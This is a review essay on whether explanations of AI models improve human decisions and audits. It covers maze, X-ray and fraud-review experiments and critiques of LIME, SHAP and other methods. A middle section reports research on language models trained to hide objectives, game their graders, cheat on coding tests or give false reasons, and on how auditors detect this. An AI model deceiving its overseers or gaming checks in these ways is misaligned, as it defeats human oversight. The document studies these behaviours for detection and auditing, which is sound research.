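In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) think that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. By this account, an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if checking it takes much less effort than doing the task. They argue that earlier experiments rarely met this condition. For example, reading an AI's argument about a passage can take about as much effort as reading the passage.

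One experiment used mazes, which are also Fok and Weld's main example of a checkable task. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. One group saw only the suggestion, and another also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path crossed a wall.

In the first study, with 340 people, the drawn path made no clear difference to over-reliance on small and medium mazes. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the suggestion. In an analysis the team had not planned in advance, those who saw the path were also more accurate overall.

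The form of the explanation mattered as much as its content. A second study presented the path as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right"), which participants had to trace through the maze themselves. On medium and large mazes, people who saw the list accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the drawn path, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. In a small third study, the AI's path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

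In a fourth study, people relied less on wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent. The drawn path again helped on large mazes in this study, which had 114 new participants, so the benefit is unlikely to have been due to chance.

The maze results are good evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but the conditions were unusually favourable to explanations. The AI was simulated, and its explanations always contained a visible error when its answer was wrong. Feature attributions such as SHAP rarely show so clearly that an answer is wrong.

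Explanations also helped professionals doing something close to their normal work in one study. In a 2024 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Senoner and colleagues had factory workers inspect electronic products for defects and radiologists look for lung lesions on chest X-rays. In both experiments, some participants saw only the AI's prediction, and others also saw a heatmap of the image regions behind it. The heatmaps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points among the factory workers (95% interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points among the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). Both gains are several times the average that Haag found.

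Heatmaps on chest X-rays helped in one of these experiments and did little in Jabbour and colleagues' trial. A likely reason is that a heatmap can show where a lesion is. Without one, a radiologist has to search the whole image, but a highlighted spot can be judged within seconds. A clinician deciding between pneumonia and heart failure has to combine the X-ray with the patient's history, and a heatmap does not shorten that work much. The participants and the models also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation.

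In both the maze and inspection tasks, finding the answer requires a long search, but the explanation points to a specific place, and the person knows enough to judge what is there at a glance. None of these tasks required the person to understand the model, and a heatmap may help an inspector simply by marking where to look. Senoner and colleagues did not include a group that saw regions marked without reference to the model, so it is unclear whether explaining the AI contributed to the gain.

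Reviewing a payment is a different kind of task, because the screen has only a few dozen details to search. An analyst can confirm in a second that the shipping address differs from the billing address, but many honest customers send gifts, so the mismatch does not establish fraud. Since such an explanation does little to make the prediction easier to check, the weak results at the merchant are roughly what we would expect. An explanation that pointed to one suspicious order in a history of several hundred might help more.

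### Whether people need to see how their decisions turned out

People might also need practice before explanations become useful. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked whether participants in the 74 papers from the 2024 review were told the right answer after each case. Only ten papers included conditions with this feedback.

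When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 standard deviations better, although the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback lets people learn when the AI is reliable, and that explanations are useful mainly once they can do this.

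There is little evidence that feedback makes explanations more helpful, though the idea is reasonable. The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 effect sizes, and none of the studies varied feedback within an experiment. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every review whether they had been right, and the explanations still did not help, so feedback is evidently not enough. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

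It would be hard to give fraud analysts useful feedback. The merchant may learn that a released payment was fraudulent only when the cardholder complains, and usually can't tell whether a blocked payment was honest. Analysts could still practise on old payments whose outcome is known. An experiment could give half the analysts explanations during this practice and then compare the two groups' decisions on new payments.

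### What the average says about a new method

The effects in Haag's studies varied around the average of 0.09 by more than chance would explain. Judging roughly from the studies' typical size and the amount of variation, the true effects probably have a standard deviation of around 0.2, so most of them would lie between about −0.3 and 0.5. Much of the variation comes from five unusual results. Without those, the average is 0.10 and the standard deviation of the true effects is nearer 0.1. However, removing unusual results always makes the rest look more alike, so the true standard deviation may be somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2.

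A new method could therefore be much better than average, but there is no reason to assume so without testing it on decisions. Citing earlier work as proof that explanations help people decide doesn't replace that test, because the earlier work supports an expected gain of about one point, with a real chance of harm.

The average is also useful for interpreting a new experiment. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.09 would take about 1,900 people per group. With 100 per group, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, researchers can reliably detect only an effect of about 0.4. If such an experiment finds a gain of 0.4, the best estimate of the true effect is smaller, because large results are more often lucky than typical ones. A standard formula for the correction is

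estimate = m + [τ² / (τ² + 2/n)] × (result − m)

where m is the average effect in earlier studies, τ is the standard deviation of the true effects, and n is the number of people per group. With m = 0.09 and τ = 0.2, a result of 0.4 shrinks to about 0.30. With m = 0.10 and τ = 0.1, it shrinks to 0.20. Either would still be a good result, equal to two or three percentage points if participants' accuracy has a spread of 10 points. With only 25 people per group, the first figure falls to 0.19.

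The correction assumes that the new experiment resembles the earlier ones. An experiment on a method that draws a checkable path through a maze resembles Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments more than a typical study of feature attributions, so the general average would underestimate how much the method helps. A paper that claims this exception should be able to state what the person checks, how long the check takes compared with doing the task unaided, and what the person would see if the AI were wrong.

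Haag's average also covers only accuracy during the task. Explanations might still save time, help people learn for later cases, or give an auditor grounds for rejecting a model, but testing each of these claims would require its own comparison with people who saw only the predictions.

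## Explanations of language models and their internals

Suppose the merchant replaces its random forest with a language model that reads the payment record and answers "block" or "release". Researchers could list the concepts that were active inside the model when it answered. They could also ask the model to explain its answer, and it might write that the device is new and the parcel is going abroad.

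The fraud analyst needs to know whether to follow the answer. An auditor needs to know something about the model, such as whether it treats buyers from some countries as suspicious, or whether its training left an unnoticed flaw. A list of active concepts describes what the model was representing at a given point, which is closer to what the auditor needs than to what the analyst needs. A written reason may explain why the model gave an answer or why the answer is right. The same sentence can do both, so readers easily take a good argument for the answer as a true account of the model.

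### Labelled features

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and single numbers in the list rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the list x into a much longer list z of "features", most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from z as accurately as it can. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the quantity that training minimizes as

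‖x − x̂(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the error in the rebuilt list x̂, the second counts the active features, and λ sets the balance between them. The formula doesn't require a feature to mean anything to a person. Features are labeled later, usually by another language model that writes a short description based on texts on which the feature is active. The label may be wrong, and even a correct label doesn't show that the feature affected the answer.

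Guo and colleagues used such features to test their decision framework on an audit. They trained one model on data with toxic comments and another on data without them. For each test comment, a judge saw the comment and the one to five most important features, then had to decide whether the model had been trained on toxic comments. Even an ideal reasoner can learn something from an explanation here, because the comment alone does not show which model processed it. With the three most important features, an ideal reasoner could get about 96% of the attainable value.

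The judge's accuracy rose by 0.00 with one or two features, 0.02 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five, well below the gains the features made possible. The fourth and fifth features would have added almost nothing for an ideal reasoner but still helped the judge, presumably because the judge had missed some of the information in the first three.

But Guo and colleagues used another language model, Qwen3-14B, as the judge instead of a person, so the 0.04 is not a behavioral value in the sense of a change in people's decisions. A human auditor might do much better or much worse. The ideal reasoner also knows how often each feature appears in each of the two models, which no real auditor of an unfamiliar model would know.

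### Simpler ways to detect a concept

An auditor can use a feature's label only if the feature responds to what the label describes. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this on two of Google's Gemma models with 500 concepts taken from the labels of the autoencoders' features. The first test was detecting which texts contained a concept. The second was steering, or changing the model's internal activity so that it writes about the concept. Another language model graded the results from 0 to 2.

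| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Autoencoder feature with that label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

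A detection score of 0.695 means that the feature responded more strongly to a text with the concept than to one without it about 70% of the time. That is poor for a feature labeled with that concept. Counting words did far better, but language models had written the test texts, and their writing habits probably made the words unusually informative.

Detection rose to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used examples to find the best feature. A suitable feature therefore often existed under another label, where an auditor relying on the labels would miss it. The researchers partly blame the automatic labelling, which favours particular words over abstract ideas.

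Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal on steering. They labelled features by matching them to Stack Exchange post tags, such as "baseball", and tuned each feature's steering strength separately. Steering with these features worked nearly as well as fine-tuning but less well than prompting. Before the test, they discarded features that seemed unlikely to steer and kept only the 50 best matches, so the result shows that some features work well but not that every concept has such a feature.

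The methods that beat the autoencoders at detection all require someone to name the concept first. An auditor may not know what to look for, and an autoencoder produces its list of features without a named concept. A fairer test is therefore to search for something not specified in advance.

### Searches for planted flaws

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could find a language model's hidden objective in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that graded its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know this then investigated the model. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only chat with it. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

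The exercise shows that people can uncover a flaw of this kind when they have enough access. It doesn't show how much sparse autoencoders contributed, because the teams that could use them could also search the training data. With only four teams, differences in skill could matter as much as differences in access. Isolating the autoencoders' contribution would require many teams with otherwise identical access, only half of which could use the autoencoders. This is hard to arrange because people cannot repeat the search once they know the answer.

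Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then tried to identify the hidden behaviour. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any of them was right.

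With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. With the best tools, the investigator succeeded 52% to 58% of the time. These tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts, such as openings of texts for the target to continue, and did not use the target's internals. When the investigator wrote the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than chat, so the gain came from automating the prompt writing. Sparse autoencoders might also do better with equally good support.

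Some successes don't show up in the averages. One set of models had a bias against AI regulation, which the investigator found in one of 16 attempts with chat, eight with an autoencoder, and 14 or 15 with several other tools. Another model cheated on programming tasks by writing code just to pass the tests. The autoencoder listed features about the format of programming contests, but the investigator didn't use this clue and kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The judge in the toxic-comment audit also failed to use an available clue.

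How much such tools help also depends on the flaw. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), tools that read or alter a model's internals helped an AI auditor find planted racial biases, but steering lowered the auditor's success at finding age bias by 0.21.

An investigator with a tool may also succeed when asking the model directly would have been enough. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*, and controlled for it by varying whether and how they trained models to explain their decisions. Each of their 720 small language models applied a hidden rule to records with ten fields, much like payment records. A third of the models gave their true reasons, a third had no training in giving reasons, and a third gave false reasons that cited unrelated fields. An AI investigator saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to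 predict the model's other decisions.

| Shown with the ten decisions | Models trained to give true reasons | Models not trained to give reasons | Models trained to give false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's written reasons | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching (a refined gradient method) | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

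The margins of error are about two points either way. Gradients, a much older kind of feature attribution, were more useful than autoencoders. In a separate check, the autoencoder scores identified the fields the rule used no better than chance. Zhong and colleagues found that several of the tools mostly show which fields the model reads, while gradients show which ones change its decision.

They also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let D be the observed decisions, V the written reasons, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's answer to it. The best attainable accuracy can then rise by at most

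√( ½ I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

where I measures how much W reveals about Y beyond what D, V and X already do. If the model has already stated its rule truthfully and completely, the limit is zero.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Testing these tools on planted flaws may make them look better than they are. According to *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), narrow training often leaves a concept active even when it is unrelated to the prompt. An investigator can succeed just by noticing that unrelated concept.

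The researchers collected strange behaviour that had arisen by itself. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. An AI predictor then had to judge whether each of many such edits would change the behaviour. It had either the conversation alone or the conversation and one of three tools that read the model's activity, including sparse autoencoders.

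None of the tools helped the AI predictor make better predictions, and results were similar with two other AI predictors. The tools changed individual answers, but the improvements and mistakes cancelled out. Their outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour without connecting them. One tool describes internal activity in sentences, but its output explicitly stated that the cause led to the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

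Anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens, so nobody needs a tool for this task. Karvonen and colleagues use it as a stand-in for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognized a test. They don't know how well a perfect tool would do, because some edits may have unpredictable effects. Still, a tool that fails on these easier questions is less likely to succeed on the harder ones.

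All the investigators in these 2026 studies were AI systems, so the results don't show what a human auditor would gain. This is less of a weakness than it would be in a study of explanations for fraud analysts, because AI agents may do much of the auditing and would then be the users.

### Predicting a model from its written reasons

In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, true reasons raised the investigator's accuracy by almost nine points. False reasons seemed to lower it by two points, within the margin of error, but they led the investigator to name the wrong fields more often than chance. So faithfulness mattered a great deal for predicting these models. An investigator who sees only the written reason can't directly tell whether it came from a model that gives true reasons or one that gives false ones.

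People may gain much less from explanations than AI investigators do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answers to related ones. The volunteers predicted correctly 61.4% of the time without the model's reasons and 63.4% with them. If we treat the 700 predictions in each round as independent, the 95% interval for the change is about −3 to 7 points. The volunteers' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, far more than the change in accuracy justified.

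Some participants found a principle in the reasons that also applied to the new question, but others relied on a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. Hong and Roth claim only that the reasons could be useful, not that they were faithful.

They gave the same kind of task to two AI judges, and accuracy rose by about 30 points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger. Part of this gain may come from the scoring. Before seeing any reasons, one judge was right only 40.5% of the time on one set of yes-or-no questions, which suggests it often declined to guess. Even so, the difference from the human result is a strong reason not to treat Qwen3-14B's gain in the toxic-comment audit as an estimate of how much people would gain.

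The benefit also depends on the task. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that written explanations helped users predict a model's news summaries but left much room for improvement with its medical suggestions.

Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that models have an advantage in reporting on themselves. They trained two models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and each predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did after training on the same data. They also trained models to write out the causes of their behaviour. This helped weak AI predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

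### Judging an answer from its written reasons

The analyst wants to know whether the model's answer is right, not what the model will do next. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* with 308 people, who answered hard factual questions with the help of a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

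The researchers had produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was. Theta did not exist, so the explanations could not describe how it had reached its answer. The experiment therefore tested the effect of a fluent justification and did not test faithfulness.

The last two columns of the table combine the rates at which people followed the AI's right and wrong answers, on the assumption that people would follow a more accurate AI at the same rates.

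| Shown with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | Accuracy if it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

People followed wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions whose true answers seem unlikely. Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. The increase for wrong answers was 4.6 points, which on its own could be chance, but it fits earlier findings with other kinds of AI. Sources reduced over-reliance, though people opened them only about a quarter of the time.

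Explanations raised overall accuracy in the last two columns despite the extra over-reliance. The gain in the last column would come mostly from people following the model more, as with Lai and Tan's highlighted hotel reviews. A justification written for a wrong answer would persuade them too.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction. Each contradiction was tied to a particular question, so the questions themselves may explain some of this difference. Still, the finding resembles the one with mazes, where a drawn path helped because people could see it cross a wall.

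### Whether to judge this research by tasks

Late in 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls on other researchers to choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and to measure progress on "proxy tasks", which stand in for those problems and give a clear result. It advises them to start with simple methods, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and to design new ones only when those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Neel Nanda (2025), cites Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model can tell that it is being tested, in which simple steering worked better than complex methods.

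The studies above give good support to the demand for simple baselines. In AxBench and AuditBench, a researcher who tested only the autoencoder could have reported that it worked, but it looked much less impressive when compared with simpler methods. However, a method can succeed at some of these tasks without explaining anything to anyone. Steering can change what a model does without an auditor reading or understanding a feature, so a good steering result is evidence that the method can control the model, but not that it helps auditors.

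Proxy tasks can also mislead. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that mostly welcomes the new approach, warns that the harder researchers optimize a proxy, the further it may drift from the real goal. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that a team trying to raise a score will stop trying to understand the model.

The case for basic science is that nobody can predict which discoveries will be useful. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks us to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had devised them. By that argument, demanding results on today's tasks could end research whose value would appear only decades later.

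That is a good reason to fund research on model internals without asking what it is for, but researchers still have to test their claims. Newton's theory predicted where the planets would be, and astronomers could check. The experiment by Karvonen and colleagues is a similar check. It tests whether an explanation can be used to predict what the model will do after an edit, whether or not anyone has a use for the prediction. A tool that fails this test has not explained that behaviour, even as basic science. The failure counts much less against researchers who claim only to describe how a network stores information.

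## The tests applied to four published papers

Anyone judging a single paper needs the main questions in a short list. Moshkovitz and colleagues end their critique of the field with a checklist of five:

1. Does the paper define precisely what its explanations should achieve, and for whom? Extracting "human-understandable concepts" without saying what a concept is would fail.
2. Could an experiment refute the main claim? A set of axioms with no evidence behind them would fail.
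3. Does the paper test faithfulness to the model in a way that fits its stated aim? A convincing picture is not a test.
4. Does it describe a concrete use? "Helps trust" is too vague.
5. Does it test the explanations on the intended users in the real setting, or at least use an automatic score that someone has validated for the task?

They concede that perhaps no single paper does all of this, but they cite papers that do each part.

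The sixth question is whether the experiment had an AI-only control or a placebo, because without one a paper could pass the first five and still attribute to its explanations a gain that came from the score alone. The seventh is whether anyone estimated how much people's decisions could improve.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME and opens with the example of a doctor whose model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as reasons for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as a reason against it, and the doctor can then judge whether to trust the prediction.

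To produce such a list, LIME makes altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words, and runs the model f on them. It then looks for the simple model g that minimizes

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g imitates f on the copies, π gives more weight to copies close to the original, and Ω penalizes complexity. The objective is precise except for π. Moshkovitz and colleagues object that nobody has said what the choice of neighbourhood is supposed to control in the explanation.

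The faithfulness test was good for its time. Ribeiro and colleagues trained product-review classifiers to use at most ten words per review, so they knew which words affected each prediction. LIME found more than 90% of those words. But the test used simple models, and LIME is meant to explain complicated ones.

The doctor needs to know whether to trust one prediction, and Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help with this only on simulated users. They declared a random quarter of the words untrustworthy, and a program had to work out from the explanation whether a prediction depended on those words. LIME did best of four methods. This shows that its explanations contain the information needed by a user who already knows which words to distrust.

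The experiments with people were about trusting a whole model. In the first, online workers chose between two classifiers that sorted texts into Christianity and atheism. One was trained on newsgroup posts that contained accidental clues, such as words in the message headers. The other was trained after the researchers had removed many of these clues. The classifier trained with the clues was more accurate on further posts from the same newsgroups (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on 1,638 web pages from elsewhere (57.3% against 69.0%). Each worker saw six documents, with up to six important words for each classifier. Four groups of 100 workers differed in whether the words came from LIME or a simpler "greedy" method, and in how a program picked the documents. All four groups were good at identifying the classifier that did better on the web pages, and workers shown LIME's words did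 better than those shown the greedy method's.

No group saw the documents without the important words, but that matters less than usual because both classifiers label most newsgroup posts correctly, so people would have had little else to go on. Choosing the right classifier adds 11.7 points of accuracy for someone who would have gone by the newsgroup scores, and about 6 points for someone who would have tossed a coin. The researchers knew the right answer because they had tested both classifiers on the web pages, and anyone who can do that doesn't need the explanations to choose between them.

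In a second experiment, workers improved the worse classifier by deleting words that looked irrelevant, in three rounds of under four minutes each. The task was debugging, and again no workers attempted it without a word list from LIME or a similar method.

In the best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a flawed classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had some training in machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible clue. After the students saw the same photographs with the patches LIME highlighted, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

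A jump from 12 to 25 is very unlikely to be chance. But the students also looked at the photographs and answered the same questions twice, and no control group did so without LIME. The students saw only a bad classifier. An explanation that made people suspicious of every classifier would have reduced their trust just as much.

Later work partly supports the finding. The husky and wolf experiment by Colin and colleagues did have control groups, and several kinds of heatmap helped people predict the classifier's output. Heatmaps unrelated to the classifier did not help: people who saw them were correct 61% of the time, against 63% for people who saw none. The experiment did not test LIME. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports a more serious limit. Explanations could reveal that a model relied on a visible false clue if the practitioner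 already knew which clue to look for, but they did not reliably expose an unknown one. Snow was an easy case, since almost half of the students had thought of it before they saw any explanation.

The evidence in the LIME paper supports the claim that lay people can use its word lists to tell which of two text classifiers relies on irrelevant words, provided the irrelevance is obvious. It doesn't support the opening example. Testing that would require doctors to make diagnoses with the prediction alone, with LIME's list, or with a list of randomly chosen symptoms, and the model would have to be wrong often enough to show whether they noticed the errors. The closest test so far is the pair of experiments at the merchant, which found no clear benefit from LIME over the score alone. Jesus and colleagues report that analysts in the first experiment liked LIME least of the three methods, probably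 because its lists varied so little from one payment to the next.

### SHAP

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) prove that, within a class of methods that includes LIME, only Shapley's formula meets three requirements. They also check whether people agree with the results, which many papers that rely on axioms don't do.

Online participants were told how a simple model worked and asked to divide the credit for its output. In the first story, a sickness score is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. Thirty people divided the 2 points of a patient with both symptoms. In the second, three men together earn a dollar for each question the highest scorer among them answers correctly. They get five, four and no answers right, so they earn $5, which 52 people divided among them.

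SHAP gives each symptom 1 point. It gives the men $3, $2 and nothing, because either of the first two men could have earned the first $4, but only the first man could have earned the fifth dollar. Lundberg and Lee found much stronger agreement between people and SHAP than between people and LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. Lundberg and Lee report only the most common answer to each story, so it is unclear how many people gave it. The first story is also an easy test, since most people would split the points evenly between two symptoms with identical roles.

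The bigger problem is that the participants already knew the rule and produced explanations rather than receiving them. The experiment therefore can't show that SHAP helps people understand a model they don't know.

An intuitive answer can even mislead, as it does with the sickness score. SHAP assigns the fever +1, but the same patient would have scored 5 instead of 2 without the fever. A doctor who read +1 as "the fever made this score higher than it would have been" would be wrong, because the fever made it lower.

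Lundberg and Lee offer their proofs and a version of the deletion test as evidence of faithfulness. In the test, they erased parts of handwritten 8s to make a network classify them as 3s, and methods closer to SHAP did better on 20 images. The paper describes no task that a decision-maker would do with the explanations.

The study supports only the conclusion that, in two small examples, people who knew the model divided credit more as SHAP does than as two rival methods do. The introduction's claim that correctly interpreting a model's output "engenders appropriate user trust" is about people who use predictions. Lundberg's later experiment with anaesthetists could not settle that claim because, as Amarasinghe and colleagues point out, it had no group with predictions alone. Later experiments at the merchant and on house-price estimates did include such a group, and SHAP added little or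 nothing. The missing experiment would count separately how often people follow right and wrong predictions with SHAP, with a placebo and with neither. If SHAP produces appropriate trust, people should follow fewer of the wrong predictions without rejecting more of the right ones.

### Feature responsiveness scores

US lenders have to tell people whom they refuse credit the main reasons, and many take the reasons from SHAP or LIME. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, examine whether an applicant could get a loan by acting on them. They define the responsiveness of feature j for an applicant x as

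μⱼ(x) = Pr( f(x + a) = approval | a ∈ Aⱼ(x) )

where Aⱼ(x) is the set of changes the applicant could make to that feature, including side effects. (Keeping an account open for three more years also makes the applicant three years older.) In their example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve the application with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always works and scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

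A computer can answer this question exactly by trying every possible change, as long as the features take a limited number of values. Cheon and colleagues did this for three public lending datasets and compared the results with the top four features from SHAP and LIME. The table gives the figures for one type of model, logistic regression, as shares of the applicants it rejected.

| Dataset | Could succeed by changing one feature | SHAP's list includes such a feature | LIME's list includes such a feature |
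|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans (5,842 people) | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| German credit (1,000 people) | 74.2% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| Give Me Credit (120,268 people) | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% |

Cheon and colleagues emphasize that 77.3% of SHAP's lists for the home equity loans contain no useful feature, but the first column shows that no list of single features could have helped 59% of those applicants. SHAP named a useful feature for more than half of the rest. On the German data, it failed completely. Sending someone a list of reasons when nothing they do will change the decision is arguably a fault in itself, and 22.2% of the refused home equity applicants were in that position.

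The new method's result, that 100% of its lists contain only responsive features, is guaranteed by its design and is not an empirical finding. The method lists only features with a score above zero, and it gives no list to applicants who have no such features.

Naming a responsive feature can still mislead an applicant. With a more complicated model, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant using 99% of their available credit whom the model would approve if they used 66%, but not if they used 55%. Another, with a monthly income of 4,100, could get the loan only by earning at least 581 less. Someone who reads "monthly income" in a refusal letter will try to earn more. The score also treats every change as equally likely, whereas applicants would start with whatever is easiest or seems most sensible. Cheon and colleagues recognize the first problem and recommend telling people the direction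 and size of the change. They also suggest weighting the score by how hard each change is.

The main experiments are calculations on data and involve no human participants. They show that SHAP and LIME often name features an applicant can't use, and that the new lists avoid this under the stated assumptions about what people can change. The paper also says that its approach "improves consumer protection", which depends on what applicants do with the letter. Researchers could test this by asking people to play refused applicants, giving them a bare refusal, SHAP's list, the responsiveness list or a specific instruction such as "reduce your credit use to 50%", and asking what they would change. Running the model on their answers would show how many would get the loan. The experiment would be cheap, and the specific instruction might well get the most people approved.

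Even a success would concern the person the decision is about, not the decision-maker. But a regulator who wants to know whether a lender's model leaves people with no way to qualify can use the 22.2% figure directly.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a program that taught itself chess and plays better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract from AlphaZero chess ideas that strong players lack, then teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

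When AlphaZero considers a position, it searches ahead and prefers one line of play to others. The researchers looked for a list of numbers v, most of them zero, that satisfies

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's internal activity along the preferred line and z⁻ its activity along a worse one. They call v a concept, because the preferred line contains more of it. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) They kept only concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped those that fitted human games as well as AlphaZero's.

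Each grandmaster first chose moves in four positions for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines in those positions and chose moves in new positions for the same concepts. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have played it.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
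| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The design has two strengths that the other three papers lack. It measured the decisions the experts made without the AI's help, and the first round showed that they had plenty of room to improve.

The grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 concepts, equally well on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks like a mistake, because any results that fit these counts would give at least about 0.32. With a standard error of 0.32, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles, so the gain is probably real but could be small.

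The cause of the grandmasters' improvement is harder to establish. They saw AlphaZero's moves in positions that v had helped to select, but they never saw v or any description of a concept. A coach with a chess engine could show them similar moves in other positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise may have primed the players to look for strange moves, although they think players this experienced are less susceptible to that.

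The study included the relevant control for the weaker version of AlphaZero, but not for the grandmasters. The weaker version learned much less from random positions in AlphaZero's games than from positions that illustrated a concept. However, training on the concept positions also made it better at random positions, so the concept positions may partly have been better training material in general.

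The experiment shows only that four exceptional players agreed with AlphaZero more often after studying its play in a dozen or so selected positions. The abstract contains the stronger claim that new knowledge was transferred from the machine to the players. The description in the body of the paper, a proof of concept, is fairer. To support the stronger claim, players would have to study concept positions for some puzzles and equally difficult random positions for others, without knowing which were which. If half of the 22-point gain came from the concepts, the experiment would need about 310 final puzzles in each condition to detect that effect, by the standard formula, even if every answer were independent. This study had 51 in total. World champions don't have that much time, so the experiment would need a larger group of ordinary grandmasters, who might need a different kind of teaching.

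### The results side by side

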